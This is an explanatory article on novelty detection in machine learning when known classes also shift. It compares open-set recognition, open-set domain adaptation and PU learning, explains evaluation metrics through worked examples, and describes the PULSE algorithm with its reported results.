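# Background shift and label shift in supervised novelty detection

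## Recognising an unfamiliar class when the familiar data also change

Supervised novelty detection uses a model trained on labelled examples of some classes to flag inputs from a class absent from that training data. An ordinary classifier cannot do this, because it can only output the classes in its training labels. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits will assign one of the ten digits to a letter of the alphabet (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*).

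Recognising an unfamiliar class is harder when the familiar classes also change. They may become more or less common relative to one another while the content of each stays the same, which is called label shift. A class may also change internally, for instance when its mix of subtypes changes. Background shift is any change in the distribution of the familiar classes, including label shift.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, illustrate the setting with photographs of scenes. A developer trains a classifier on indoor photographs with two labels, "shopping" and "workplace". In deployment the classifier also receives photographs of mountains and hills, which neither label fits. The indoor photographs change too, because each indoor class contains subtypes, such as bakery shops or banquet halls, whose proportions differ from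 those in the training set. The learner has no labels for these subtypes.

The labelled photographs on which the developer trains the model are the source data. The unlabelled photographs that arrive in deployment are the target data. "Shopping" and "workplace" are known classes, because the source data contain labelled examples of them, and the outdoor scenes form the novel class. The symbol α stands for the novel class's share of the target data. With x for an input, Pₛ for the source distribution and Pₜ for the target distribution, the target is a mixture of two parts:

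Pₜ(x) = (1 − α) · Pₜ(x | known) + α · Pₜ(x | novel)

The learner has a sample from the whole mixture, but no record of which part each example came from and usually no value for α.

If the known classes stayed the same, Pₜ(x | known) would equal Pₛ(x), and the novel class would be the only difference between the two datasets. Only the novel class could then make a kind of input more common in the target than in the source. If the known classes can also change, the increase could come from them or from the novel class, and the unlabelled data don't show which.

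Wald and Saria (2023), in *Birds of an Odd Feather*, use the same mixture but treat everything familiar as a single known class. Their motivating case is a hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic. Patients with a new disease arrived, and the ordinary patients also changed. At first only those with urgent needs came, and later those with planned surgery returned. A detector that assumes the population of ordinary patients stays the same does not fit this situation.

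### Four neighbouring tasks

Several research fields study the detection of unfamiliar classes, and their names overlap. They differ mainly in the data available during training.

| Task | Data available in training | Known classes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Labelled source data | Usually several | A novelty score, alongside the usual classification |
| Open-set recognition | Labelled source data; on some accounts also unlabelled target data or examples of other classes | Several | A known class or "novel" |
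| Open-set domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target data | One or more | A known class or "novel" |
| PU learning | Examples of one known class and unlabelled target data | One | "Known" or "novel" |

In out-of-distribution detection, the learner trains on source data alone and scores each later input by how unfamiliar it looks. A common baseline flags an input if the classifier's highest class probability is low. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that most work in the field looks for inputs whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. Because the learner has no examples of the novel class, even unlabelled ones, it cannot adjust its score to the class that actually appears. Wald and Saria add that without target data, error guarantees require restrictive assumptions about the model and the target distribution.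 They therefore let the learner train on target data, which is reasonable wherever an operator can update the detector after new data come in.

Open-set recognition requires a model to classify known inputs correctly and reject the rest. Definitions of its scope differ. Yang and colleagues hold that open-set recognition discourages extra training data by design, whereas out-of-distribution detection permits it. Bisgin and colleagues, however, describe a family of open-set methods that need extra data in the form of "negative" examples from outside the known classes. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, the open-set learner also has access to unlabelled target data, and the field differs from open-set domain adaptation in its assumption that the known classes do not shift.

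Other researchers think out-of-distribution detection and open-set recognition differ in little more than how methods are tested. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection usually take their unfamiliar images from a different dataset, while those in open-set recognition hold out some classes of the same dataset. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks and found that the methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) also names the benchmark setup as the main difference. The field a method is assigned to is therefore a poor guide to what it can do. It is more useful to know whether the method trains on target data and whether it allows for change in the known classes.

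Open-set domain adaptation allows for both a novel class and a shift in the known ones. The learner has labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and must classify the known classes under their new conditions while separating out the novel class. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, describe the usual method as two steps: align the source and target representations of the known classes, then train a discriminator to reject the novel class. They object that most of this work is guided by benchmark datasets and leaves unclear what kind of shift a method can handle. They argue that without assumptions about how the known classes shift and how the novel class relates to them, the learner can only guess.

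PU learning, short for learning from positive and unlabelled data, is the case with one known class. The learner has examples of that class, called "positive", and an unlabelled mixture of the known and novel classes. It has to estimate the proportions of the mixture and train a classifier to separate known inputs from novel ones. Theorists often study this case because they only have to consider whether an input is novel, not which known class it belongs to. PU learning also requires the unlabelled mixture, so having one known class is not enough to make a problem PU learning. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), for instance, uses "novelty detection" for open-set recognition with a single known class.

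### Two meanings of "supervised"

In the broad sense, novelty detection is supervised when the model learns from labelled examples of the known classes. The novel class has no labels. If nobody has yet identified the novel class, an operator can use only methods that are supervised in this sense or not supervised at all.

In the narrow sense, supervised novelty detection uses labels for the novel class as well as the known ones. *Improving Novelty Detection using the Reconstructions of Nearest Neighbours* (2021) reserves "supervised" for methods where both the normal and the anomalous classes are known beforehand, and notes that this is impossible in many settings. Chaudhari and colleagues use "supervised novelty detection" in this sense for a check on their datasets. They train an "oracle", a classifier with access to labelled novel examples, to see whether the novel class can be distinguished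 from the known ones. They treat scores above 0.98 on two standard metrics, AUROC and AUPRC, as ideal.

Such an oracle helps to diagnose why a detector fails. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (2022) explains that if even a network trained on all the classes performs badly, the architecture may be too weak or the images may lack the necessary information. If the oracle succeeds where the ordinary detector fails, the images contain the information but the detector did not extract it. The oracle can be used only in experiments, because the labels it needs for a new class do not exist when that class first appears in deployment.

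The meaning of "semi-supervised" also varies between papers. In *Improving Novelty Detection* it means training on normal data only, while in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) it means adding an unlabelled set that contains both known and novel inputs, as in open-set domain adaptation.

### Measuring a detector on 1,000 images

Suppose that 1,000 target images arrive, of which 70 are novel and 930 belong to known classes, so that α is 0.07. A detector sorts them into three bands by novelty score:

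| Novelty score | Novel images | Known images |
|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 93 |
| Middle | 7 | 93 |
| Low | 0 | 744 |

The operator flags the high band. Recall, the fraction of novel images that the detector flags, is 63 out of 70, or 90%. The false positive rate, the fraction of known images that it wrongly flags, is 93 out of 930, or 10%. Precision, the fraction of alarms that are correct, is only 63 out of 156, or about 40%.

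The cause is the rarity of the novel class. With r for recall and f for the false positive rate on known target images,

precision = αr / (αr + (1 − α)f)

When 7% of the images are novel (α = 0.07) and recall is 90%, the false positive rate must be below about 6.8% for correct alarms to outnumber false ones. If half of the 1,000 images were novel, 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would give 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 90%.

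AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random novel image scores higher than a random known one, with ties counting half. For this detector it is 0.94, where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. It would still be 0.94 if half the images were novel, because it compares one novel image with one known image, regardless of how many there are of each. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC even when most of the images it flags are known. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warn that readers of ROC curves tend to misinterpret specificity, the fraction of negatives left unflagged, when negatives vastly outnumber positives. This detector's specificity is 90%, but it still flags 93 known images.

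AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on α. Computed as the average precision over the novel images, it is about 0.39 for this detector, compared with about 0.07 for a random ranking. If half the images were novel, the detector's AUPRC would be about 0.89. Chaudhari and colleagues found a similar gap between AUROC and AUPRC in experiments on scene photographs with α around 0.07. A domain discriminator, which is a classifier trained to tell source examples from target examples, had an average AUROC of 0.91 but an average AUPRC of only 0.54.

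An AUPRC figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which class counts as positive. Yang and colleagues point out that both choices are in use. The detector in the example would score 0.99 instead of 0.39 if known images were the positive class.

Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC is the better metric for rare classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that imbalance alone favours it. They prove that AUROC equals one minus the average false positive rate over thresholds set at the scores of the positive examples. AUPRC uses the same false positive rates but divides each by the fraction of all inputs flagged at that threshold, so errors near the top of the ranking count more. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on which errors do more harm. They also show that AUPRC can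 favour improvements in subpopulations where positives are common over improvements in other subpopulations. Chaudhari and colleagues cite this work but still prefer AUPRC when the novel class is very rare, because they care about the inputs with the highest novelty scores. This is a sound reason when an operator has limited time to inspect alarms.

The area under a performance curve is no substitute for checking performance at the threshold in use. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) shows precision-recall curves from an advertising competition in which the algorithm with the largest area was almost never the best at any given level of recall.

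Neither area measures whether the known images receive the right class. Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate, or OSCR, to measure this. At each threshold, it compares the fraction of known images that the system both accepts as known and classifies correctly with the fraction of novel images that it accepts as known. In the example, the system accepts 837 known images. If it classifies 651 of them correctly, the first fraction is 651 out of 930, or 70%, and the second is 7 out of 70, or 10%. Plotting these pairs over all thresholds gives the OSCR curve. Many papers report a single OSCR number without explaining how they computed it; Bisgin and colleagues assume that it is the area under the curve. Because each fraction is computed within its own group, OSCR, like AUROC, does not reflect how rare the novel class is.

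Dhamija and colleagues call the second number the false positive rate, which reverses the meaning given above. Their false positive is a novel input accepted as known, not a known input flagged as novel. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) still uses the reversed meaning, reporting AUROC, OSCR and the false positive rate at the threshold where the system accepts 95% of known signals. Chaudhari and colleagues also use "recall" for the fraction of all target examples that a detector flags, which is 15.6% in the example, not 90%.

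The operator cannot compute any of these target figures directly, because the target data have no labels. But the operator can measure the source false positive rate, β, which is the fraction of source examples that the detector wrongly flags as novel. Suppose that banquet halls make up 1% of the source images and that the detector flags all of them and no other source image. Then β is 1%, and the operator expects about nine false alarms among 930 known images. If banquet halls grow to 10% of the known images in the target, the detector raises 93 false alarms. The detector and the appearance of banquet halls have not changed, but the extra alarms look just like the arrival of a new class. The operator therefore needs to know which changes in the known classes will be flagged as novelty.

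## Background shift, label shift and covariate shift defined and compared

The background distribution is the joint distribution of inputs and labels over the known classes. In the source data this is Pₛ(x, y), because every source example belongs to a known class. In the target data it is Pₜ(x, y | known), which leaves out the novel class. Background shift is any difference between these two distributions.

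A comparison of class frequencies must also leave out the novel class. Suppose "shopping" and "workplace" each make up half of the source, and a novel class takes 7% of the target. If each known class falls to 46.5% of the target, it still makes up half of the known images, and the background distribution has not shifted.

### What changes and what stays fixed

A joint distribution can be written as a product in two ways:

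P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(y) is the frequency of each class, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs within a class. P(x) is the distribution of inputs regardless of label, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label for a given input. Each shift is defined using some of these four terms, computed over the known classes only.

| Shift | P(y) | P(x∣y) | P(x) | P(y∣x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
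| Label shift | Changes | Fixed | Usually changes | Usually changes |
| Covariate shift | May change | May change | Changes | Fixed |
| Concept shift with unchanged inputs | May change | Usually changes | Fixed | Changes |
| Background shift | May change | May change | May change | May change |

The shifts in the other rows are special cases of background shift. A method that handles label shift but not background shift needs P(x | y) to stay fixed.

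Label shift suits problems where the class causes the input. For example, a disease causes symptoms, so its prevalence can rise while its symptoms stay the same. The *Dive into Deep Learning* textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends assuming label shift in such cases and covariate shift where the input causes the label. Garg and colleagues extend label shift to allow a novel class. In their definition, Pₛ(x | y) equals Pₜ(x | y) for every known class, each known class makes up at least some minimum share of the source, and the novel class is absent from the source. Class frequencies may also differ because of how researchers collected the training data. For example, *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) assumes that researchers fixed the number of training examples per class in advance.

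In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) call label shift "prior probability shift" and list other names for it, including "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift". They tested methods that estimate class frequencies in unlabelled data. Many methods that were robust to label shift were not robust to other shifts, and none was robust to every type they simulated.

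Chaudhari and colleagues changed their definition of background shift between versions of their paper. Earlier versions applied the term only to shifts that preserve support overlap, the condition that every kind of known-class input in the target can also occur in the source. The newest version defines background shift as any difference between the two joint distributions and makes support overlap a separate assumption, although its introduction still describes background shift as a shift with overlapping supports. The newer definition is clearer because it separates the shift itself from the conditions a method needs to handle it. A shift that violates support overlap still counts as background shift under this definition, but their guarantees do not cover it.

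Overlap restricts which images can occur, but not how often they occur. Banquet halls can grow from 1% of the known images to 10%, or even 90%, without violating it. If the source has no banquet halls, adding them in the target violates overlap unless they look just like something else in the source.

### A change inside one class

Suppose the source contains 500 "shopping" images and 500 "workplace" images. Of the shopping images, 400 show bakeries and 100 show banquet halls. A target sample also has 500 images from each of these known classes, but 100 of the shopping images show bakeries and 400 show banquet halls. The workplace images have not changed.

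The share of bakeries within "shopping" has fallen from 80% to 20%, so P(x | y) has changed and this is not label shift. P(y) is still one half for each class, so the change could not be detected from the new class frequencies, even if they were known exactly.

The change is covariate shift if the images determine the class. When every photograph of a bakery or a banquet hall is recognisable as "shopping", that label has probability 1 for those photographs in both datasets. Only the frequency of the inputs has changed, with bakeries going from 40% of the known images to 10% and banquet halls from 10% to 40%. *SKADA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of domain adaptation methods, uses "conditional shift" for a change in either P(x | y) or P(y | x), so the change in P(x | y) here is also a conditional shift.

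Now suppose that half of the banquet-hall photographs and half of the conference-room photographs show an empty room with rows of tables, and that nothing in the image reveals which kind of room it is. No other photographs look like this. Conference rooms make up half of "workplace" in both datasets.

| Images of an empty room with tables | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| From banquet halls ("shopping") | 50 | 200 |
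| From conference rooms ("workplace") | 125 | 125 |
| Probability that the label is "shopping" | 50/175 ≈ 0.29 | 200/325 ≈ 0.62 |

Images of empty rooms with tables have risen from 10% to 40% of the shopping class, so this is still not label shift. It is no longer covariate shift either, because the probability of "shopping" given such an image has more than doubled. The best guess for the image has changed from "workplace" in the source to "shopping" in the target. The change is a background shift that fits neither narrower category.

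The type of shift also depends on what the input contains. If each photograph came with a record of the type of building, the learner could tell the two kinds of room apart, P(y | x) would stay fixed, and the same events would count as covariate shift. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether covariate shift still holds when the inputs carry less information. In this example it does not, because P(y | x) changes without the building record.

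### The same change with and without subtype labels

Changes in the mix of subtypes have a simple general form. Wald and Saria write the known part of each dataset as a mixture of the same subpopulations with different weights:

Pₛ(x) = Σᵢ γᵢ · Gᵢ(x)

Pₜ(x | known) = Σᵢ γ̂ᵢ · Gᵢ(x)

Gᵢ is the distribution of inputs in subpopulation i. The weights γᵢ and γ̂ᵢ are its shares of the known data in the source and target, and each set of weights sums to one. In the example, with the remaining workplace images as a fourth subtype, the weights are:

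| Subtype | Class | Source weight γ | Target weight γ̂ | Ratio γ̂/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Shopping | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Banquet hall | Shopping | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| Conference room | Workplace | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Other workplace | Workplace | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

If the learner's labels name the four subtypes, then P(x | y) is Gᵢ, which is the same in both datasets. Only the label frequencies have changed, so this is label shift. If the labels name only the two classes, the distribution of shopping images is

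Pₛ(x | shopping) = 0.8 · G(bakery) + 0.2 · G(banquet hall)

in the source, and the two weights swap in the target. With these labels, the change is a background shift and not label shift. The photographs are identical in both cases, and only the labels differ. When the subtypes look different from one another, a reweighting is label shift at the level of classes only if all the subtypes within each class grow or shrink by the same factor.

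*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) similarly observes that when a hidden attribute varies between environments, joining it to the class as an "extended label" makes the problem resemble label shift.

The learner needs subtype labels only in the source. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, show this for problems without a novel class. With u for the subgroup, the correct prediction in the target is

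Pₜ(y | x) ∝ Σᵤ Pₛ(y | x, u) · Pₛ(u | x) · Pₜ(u) / Pₛ(u)

The source data provide everything except Pₜ(u), and label-shift methods can estimate the ratio Pₜ(u) / Pₛ(u) from unlabelled target data. For the empty room with tables, the source probabilities are 2/7 for a banquet hall and 5/7 for a conference room. Multiplying them by the ratios 4 and 1 gives 8/7 and 5/7, and normalizing gives the correct probability of "shopping", 8/13, or 0.62.

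A learner with only class labels cannot make this correction. Neither class has changed in frequency, so both class ratios are 1 and the prediction stays at 0.29. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues derive a general form of this error, which depends on the gap between the ratio for the class and the ratios for its subgroups. They also show that assuming covariate shift leads to error, because the learner then keeps the source value of P(y | x).

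Labeling more subtypes can remedy background shift when the relevant subtypes are few and known in advance. Wald and Saria doubt that this works for a hospital, which would have to define every group of patients whose numbers might change, record which patients belong to each group and estimate each change accurately. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also treat the case where subgroup labels are missing even from the source data. Their solution requires two other kinds of source variable: a "concept", such as a physician's summary, and a "proxy" for the subgroup, such as the region where a patient lives. A developer who has only images and class labels therefore cannot use it.

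### Sketches, new labelling rules and separable classes

Suppose the source contains photographs and the target contains sketches of the same kinds of place. This is a background shift because the joint distribution has changed. However, overlap fails because the source cannot produce a sketch. The earlier definition by Chaudhari and colleagues would have excluded this case.

It is less clear whether the change is also a covariate shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates covariate shift with a cat and dog classifier that is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons, and a person would label both by the same rule. But Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a source distribution determines P(y | x) only for inputs that can occur in it. If the source contains only photographs, its P(y | x) for a sketch is arbitrary, so the average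 change in P(y | x) over the sketches could be anything.

Their alternative matches source inputs to target inputs so that the total distance between matched inputs is small, subject to a smoothing term. It then compares the labels within each matched pair. This measure is well defined even without overlap, but it requires labels in both datasets, so it cannot classify a shift in unlabelled target data.

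The usual correction for covariate shift, which weights each source example by Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x), also fails here. In the example above, the weight would be 4 for a recognisable banquet hall, but it is undefined for a sketch because Pₛ(x) is zero. Garg and colleagues point out that recent work on domain adaptation often uses benchmarks whose source and target don't overlap and are connected only by an intuitive sense of similar meaning.

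A missing subtype causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose supermarkets never appeared in the source but belong to "shopping" in the target. Without labels, the learner cannot distinguish them from a novel class, so detection guarantees need an assumption such as overlap.

The labelling rule can also change while the distribution of inputs stays the same, which is a form of concept shift. In an extreme case from Dive into Deep Learning, every "cat" becomes a "dog" and every "dog" a "cat". This is also a background shift, because the joint distribution has changed. Unlabelled data cannot reveal it, because P(x) is unchanged. A detector that scores only the input raises no extra false alarms, even though a previously perfect classifier would now get every label wrong.

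Other rule changes do affect novelty detection. If banquet halls stop counting as "shopping" and fit no other known class, they become novel, even though the source contains many of them. This violates separability, which requires that novel inputs never occur in the source.

When the input always determines the class and the labelling rule stays the same, P(y | x) cannot change. Every background shift with overlap is then a covariate shift, and label shift is one kind of covariate shift. For example, if "shopping" grows from 50% to 80% of the known images while its mix of subtypes stays the same, the change is both a label shift and a covariate shift. The swap between recognisable bakeries and banquet halls is only a covariate shift. When both apply, Dive into Deep Learning notes that methods based on label shift are often preferable, because they work with a short list of classes rather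 than high-dimensional inputs.

For this reason, Chaudhari and colleagues do not require the known classes to be separable from one another. That requirement would have limited their problem to covariate shift. They assume separability only between the novel class and the known ones, so images can be ambiguous between "shopping" and "workplace".

### Other meanings of "background shift"

In research on text, "background" refers to part of the input. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) divide a text's features into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background feature. Moving from film reviews to book reviews mostly changes the background features, a change they call background shift. Semantic shift is a change in the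 semantic features, as when an unseen class appears. The swap between bakeries and banquet halls would not be a background shift in this sense, because the features that distinguish those places also help identify the class.

The aim also differs. Arora and colleagues count both types of shifted text as out-of-distribution, so a detector succeeds when it flags them. In open-set domain adaptation, a film review from an unfamiliar website still belongs to a known class, and flagging it is a false alarm. One of Arora and colleagues' detectors scored texts by how poorly a language model predicted them. It separated one collection of film reviews from another with an AUROC of 0.98, although a sentiment classifier trained on the first collection lost only 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on the second. On unseen categories of news, its AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.79 for a detector based on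 the classifier's confidence. A detector that scores highly on "background shift" in this sense can therefore be prone to false alarms in open-set domain adaptation. Arora and colleagues suggest that adaptation may suit such shifts better than detection.

The textual meaning is still in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) tests semantic and background shift separately and presents a method that does best on background shift and less well on semantic shift.

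"Covariate shift" also has a narrower meaning in research on out-of-distribution detection. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which P(y | x) stays fixed, but treats covariate shift as a type of input from outside the training distribution. Its examples include new backgrounds and sensor characteristics. A change in the proportions of familiar inputs, such as more banquet halls and fewer bakeries, would not count as covariate shift in this sense.

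"Background statistics" pose a different problem, which can arise even when the known classes have not changed. Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generative model on pictures of clothing and found that it gave higher likelihoods to pictures of digits. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of black pixels, which is larger in the pictures of digits. As a novelty score, it had an AUROC of only 0.09, so it usually ranked the images in the wrong order. Comparing the likelihood with that of a second model, trained to capture the background statistics, raised the AUROC to 0.996. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that users must first discover the background statistics of their own data and train a model of them.

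Finally, some researchers use "background shift" to mean a change in the literal backdrop of an image. Qu, Fu and Fan (2025), in *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts*, trained detectors on digits against blue, yellow and white backdrops and tested them with a green one. This is a background shift without overlap, since no training image had a green backdrop. The detectors had to flag an unfamiliar digit and accept familiar digits despite the new colour. One existing method, ALAD, had an average AUROC of only 0.18.

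Backdrops can also mislead a classifier that has learned to associate them with particular classes, such as roads with cars. In *BackMix* (2025), Wang, Mu and colleagues replaced the backdrops of known objects in test photographs with backdrops from other images. A standard classifier's accuracy on known classes fell from 80.1% to 69.3%, and its AUROC for detecting unknown classes fell from 0.67 to 0.59. Replacing the backdrops changes P(x | y), so this is also a background shift in the broad sense. Such a shift can occur even when every backdrop is familiar, as with the banquet halls.

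## Finding a novel class when only class frequencies change

Under label shift, each known class looks the same in the target as in the source. The source data therefore show what every known class will look like in deployment, and only its frequency is unknown. Garg and colleagues call the problem open set label shift when a novel class may also appear. With πⱼ for known class j's share of the whole target, the target distribution is

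Pₜ(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ · Pₛ(x | j) + α · Pₜ(x | novel)

The learner can estimate Pₜ(x) from the unlabelled target data and each Pₛ(x | j) from the labelled source data. If it also knew the shares, it could subtract the known classes' distributions, each weighted by its share, from Pₜ(x) to recover the novel class, and use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that any input is novel. The main problem is therefore to find the shares.

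### When the target data determine the shares

Even when the class distributions stay fixed, the target data do not determine the class shares. As *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* explains, one can always shrink every known share by the same factor and count the removed inputs as novel. Suppose two known classes make up 50% and 40% of the target and the novel class makes up 10%. The same data also fit shares of 25%, 20% and 55%, with a novel class in which 82% of inputs look exactly like known ones. The learner needs an assumption about the novel class to rule this out.

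Garg and colleagues prove that, when every class occurs in the target, the data can determine the class shares only under a condition they call weak positivity. This condition requires a set of inputs that the novel class never produces. Within that set, the distributions of the known classes must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If one were, different shares could give the same total distribution on that set.

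Weak positivity is not sufficient, because it does not specify which inputs never occur in the novel class. Garg and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs and two known classes. The same target data fit known-class shares of 0.3 and 0.3 with α = 0.4, but also shares of 0.19 and 0.5 with α = 0.31. Both solutions satisfy weak positivity, but the set of inputs that never occur in the novel class differs between them.

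They prove that either of two stronger conditions is enough:

- **Strong positivity:** each known class has some telltale inputs that no other class, known or novel, ever produces. A photograph of a bakery counter might be one for "shopping". Elsewhere the classes can resemble one another, and the novel class can resemble all of them.
- **Separability:** the novel class never produces an input that the source could produce. Garg and colleagues add linear independence of the known classes, because they also want each known class's share. The known classes can then overlap everywhere, like two diseases with the same symptoms in different proportions.

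Under strong positivity, a simple formula gives each share:

πⱼ = the smallest value of Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x | j) over inputs x that class j can produce

Class j contributes πⱼ · Pₛ(x | j) to the target, and other classes can only add to it. The ratio is therefore at least πⱼ, and it equals πⱼ on the telltale inputs.

### A worked example with three regions

Suppose there are two known classes, and the possible inputs fall into three regions. Region R1 contains 80% of class 1 and none of class 2. Region R2 contains 60% of class 2 and none of class 1. The novel class lies entirely in the third region, R3.

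| Region | Fraction of class 1 | Fraction of class 2 | Fraction of novel class | Fraction of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| R2 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| R3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.36 |

The learner gets the two known-class columns from the source and the last column from the target. Only class 1 has points in R1, so its share of the target is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. Likewise, the share of class 2 is 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.4. The novel class makes up the rest, so α = 0.1.

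The learner does not need to know beforehand that R1 is the telltale region for class 1, because the smaller ratio is the right one. The ratio for class 1 is 0.5 in R1 and 0.36 / 0.20 = 1.8 in R3, so the right value is 0.5.

The learner cannot identify the novel inputs from α alone. R3 contains 0.10 of the target from class 1, 0.16 from class 2 and 0.10 from the novel class. If the learner could see only an input's region, an input in R3 would have a 28% chance of being novel. The learner's best guess would be class 2, so it would miss every novel input. To find novel inputs, it needs features that distinguish them from inputs from the known classes in R3.

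The answer also depends on the novel class having no points in R1 or R2. If 20% of the novel class fell in R1, R1 would hold 0.42 of the target. The estimated share of class 1 would rise to 0.525, and the estimate of α would fall to 0.075.

### How PULSE works

Garg and colleagues' algorithm PULSE (positive and unlabeled learning post label shift estimation) uses a classifier's scores to find the telltale regions of a photograph collection, which nobody can list by hand.

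A more obvious method, called k-PU, solves one PU task for each of the k known classes, treating that class as positive and everything else as negative. It then subtracts the sum of the estimated class shares from 1 to get α. But PU methods tend to overestimate the positive share, and these errors add up across classes. With 85 known classes, an overestimate of 0.002 per class would lower the estimate of α by 0.17.

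PULSE instead reduces the problem to a single PU task, in five steps.

**1. Training a source classifier.** The learner sets aside part of the source and target data, then trains an ordinary classifier of the known classes on the remaining source data.

**2. Estimate the relative frequencies of the known classes.** For each class, the learner looks at the inputs that the classifier assigns to it with a score above some threshold. If nearly all of these inputs belong to the class, they play the part of R1. The estimated share is

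fraction of target inputs above the threshold / fraction of the class's source inputs above the threshold

The algorithm picks the threshold that makes this ratio small, with a penalty for thresholds that leave too few source examples to give a reliable estimate. It then rescales the shares to sum to 1 over the known classes. In the three-region example, 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.56 and 0.44. Rescaling removes any error that multiplies every share by the same factor. If both shares were 10% too high, at 0.55 and 0.44, subtracting them from 1 would give α = 0.01 instead of 0.1, but the rescaled values would still be 0.56 and 0.44.

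**3. Resample the source.** The learner draws source examples in the estimated proportions. If the classes were equally common in the source, a new sample of 1,000 would contain about 556 examples of class 1 and 444 of class 2. Under label shift, this sample has the same distribution as the known part of the target. The learner can now use PU learning, treating all the known classes as one positive class and the target as the unlabelled mixture.

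**4. Train a discriminator and estimate α.** A plain domain discriminator learns to label every target example "target", although in this case 90% of them come from known classes. A large network can memorise those examples and then classify them as novel. PULSE therefore ranks the target examples by how badly the discriminator fits them as novel, and discards the worst-fitting fraction 1 − α before each pass through the data. With 1,000 target examples and a current estimate of α = 0.1, it trains on the 100 that look most novel. After each pass, it re-estimates α by applying the threshold method of step 2 to the discriminator's scores. The first few passes use plain domain discrimination, because early estimates of α are often so close to zero that the algorithm would discard every target example.

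**5. Combine the two models.** The discriminator gives the probability d that an input is known, so the probability that it is novel is 1 − d. PULSE divides d among the known classes using the source classifier's probabilities, reweighted for the new class frequencies. Suppose d is 0.3 and the source classifier assigns equal probabilities to the two known classes. After reweighting, the final probabilities are 0.70 for novel, 0.17 for class 1 and 0.13 for class 2.

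Garg and colleagues prove that the estimated shares converge to the true ones if, for every class, all inputs that score above some threshold belong to that class. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The bound on the error grows with the number of known classes. If inputs from other classes also score above the threshold, some error remains however much data the learner has, as when the novel class entered R1.

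Their proof for the discriminator is narrower, covering a linear classifier that separates two Gaussian-shaped groups with a gap between them, given unlimited data and the true value of α. For deep networks, the evidence for step 4 is experimental.

### PULSE's results in 2022

Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on seven datasets of images, text and cell measurements. They merged some randomly chosen classes into a single novel class and split each remaining class at random between source and target, in varying proportions. The random split makes label shift hold by construction.

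They compared PULSE with five open-set domain adaptation methods (BODA, STA, CMU, DANCE and UAN). The other baselines were the source classifier alone, a domain discriminator and k-PU. The table gives accuracy on all target examples, counting the novel class as one more class, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Known classes | α | BODA | k-PU | PULSE | PULSE's error in α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
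| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 9 | 0.22 | 63.1% | 83.6% | 86.1% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 85 | 0.30 | 36.1% | 36.3% | 63.4% | 0.078 |
| Entity30 (objects and animals) | 24 | 0.39 | 42.2% | 50.7% | 58.0% | 0.054 |
| Newsgroups-20 (online posts) | 16 | 0.37 | 43.4% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 0.061 |
| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 28 | 0.64 | 76.5% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 0.058 |
| BreakHis (breast tumours) | 6 | 0.27 | 71.5% | 75.6% | 79.1% | 0.054 |
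| DermNet (skin diseases) | 18 | 0.31 | 43.8% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 0.043 |

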